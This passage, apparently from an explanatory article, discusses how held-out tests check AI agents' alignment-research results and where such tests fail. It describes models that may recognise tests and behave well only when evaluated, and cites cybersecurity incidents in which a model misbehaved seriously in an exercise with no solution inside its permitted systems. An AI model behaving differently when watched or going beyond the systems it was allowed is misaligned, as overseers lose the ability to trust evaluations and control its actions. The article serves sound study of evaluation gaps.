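Held-out tests can also catch some misleading results that the original score wouldn't reveal. When the agents in one experiment worked on only one benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to others. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues required the agents to propose more original methods. The resulting method for sycophancy did at least as well on the benchmarks the agents were working on, but worse in Petri's invented conversations.

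This is a good answer for known failures that different tests can measure in different ways, but it is less convincing when all the tests share a weakness. If a model recognises both the visible benchmark and the held-out one as tests, it may behave well on both but not in ordinary use. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that increased test awareness, but this protects only against awareness that their measure can detect.

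The researchers acknowledge that benchmarks and automated audits are only proxies for how a model will behave after release. They also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Agents can't work on a failure that has no benchmark, perhaps because the failure is new or was too rare in earlier models for anyone to write one.

The cybersecurity incidents are an example of such a gap. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within the permitted systems and gave conflicting signs of whether the setting was real. The company has since added such a test, and thinks its tests probably have other gaps.
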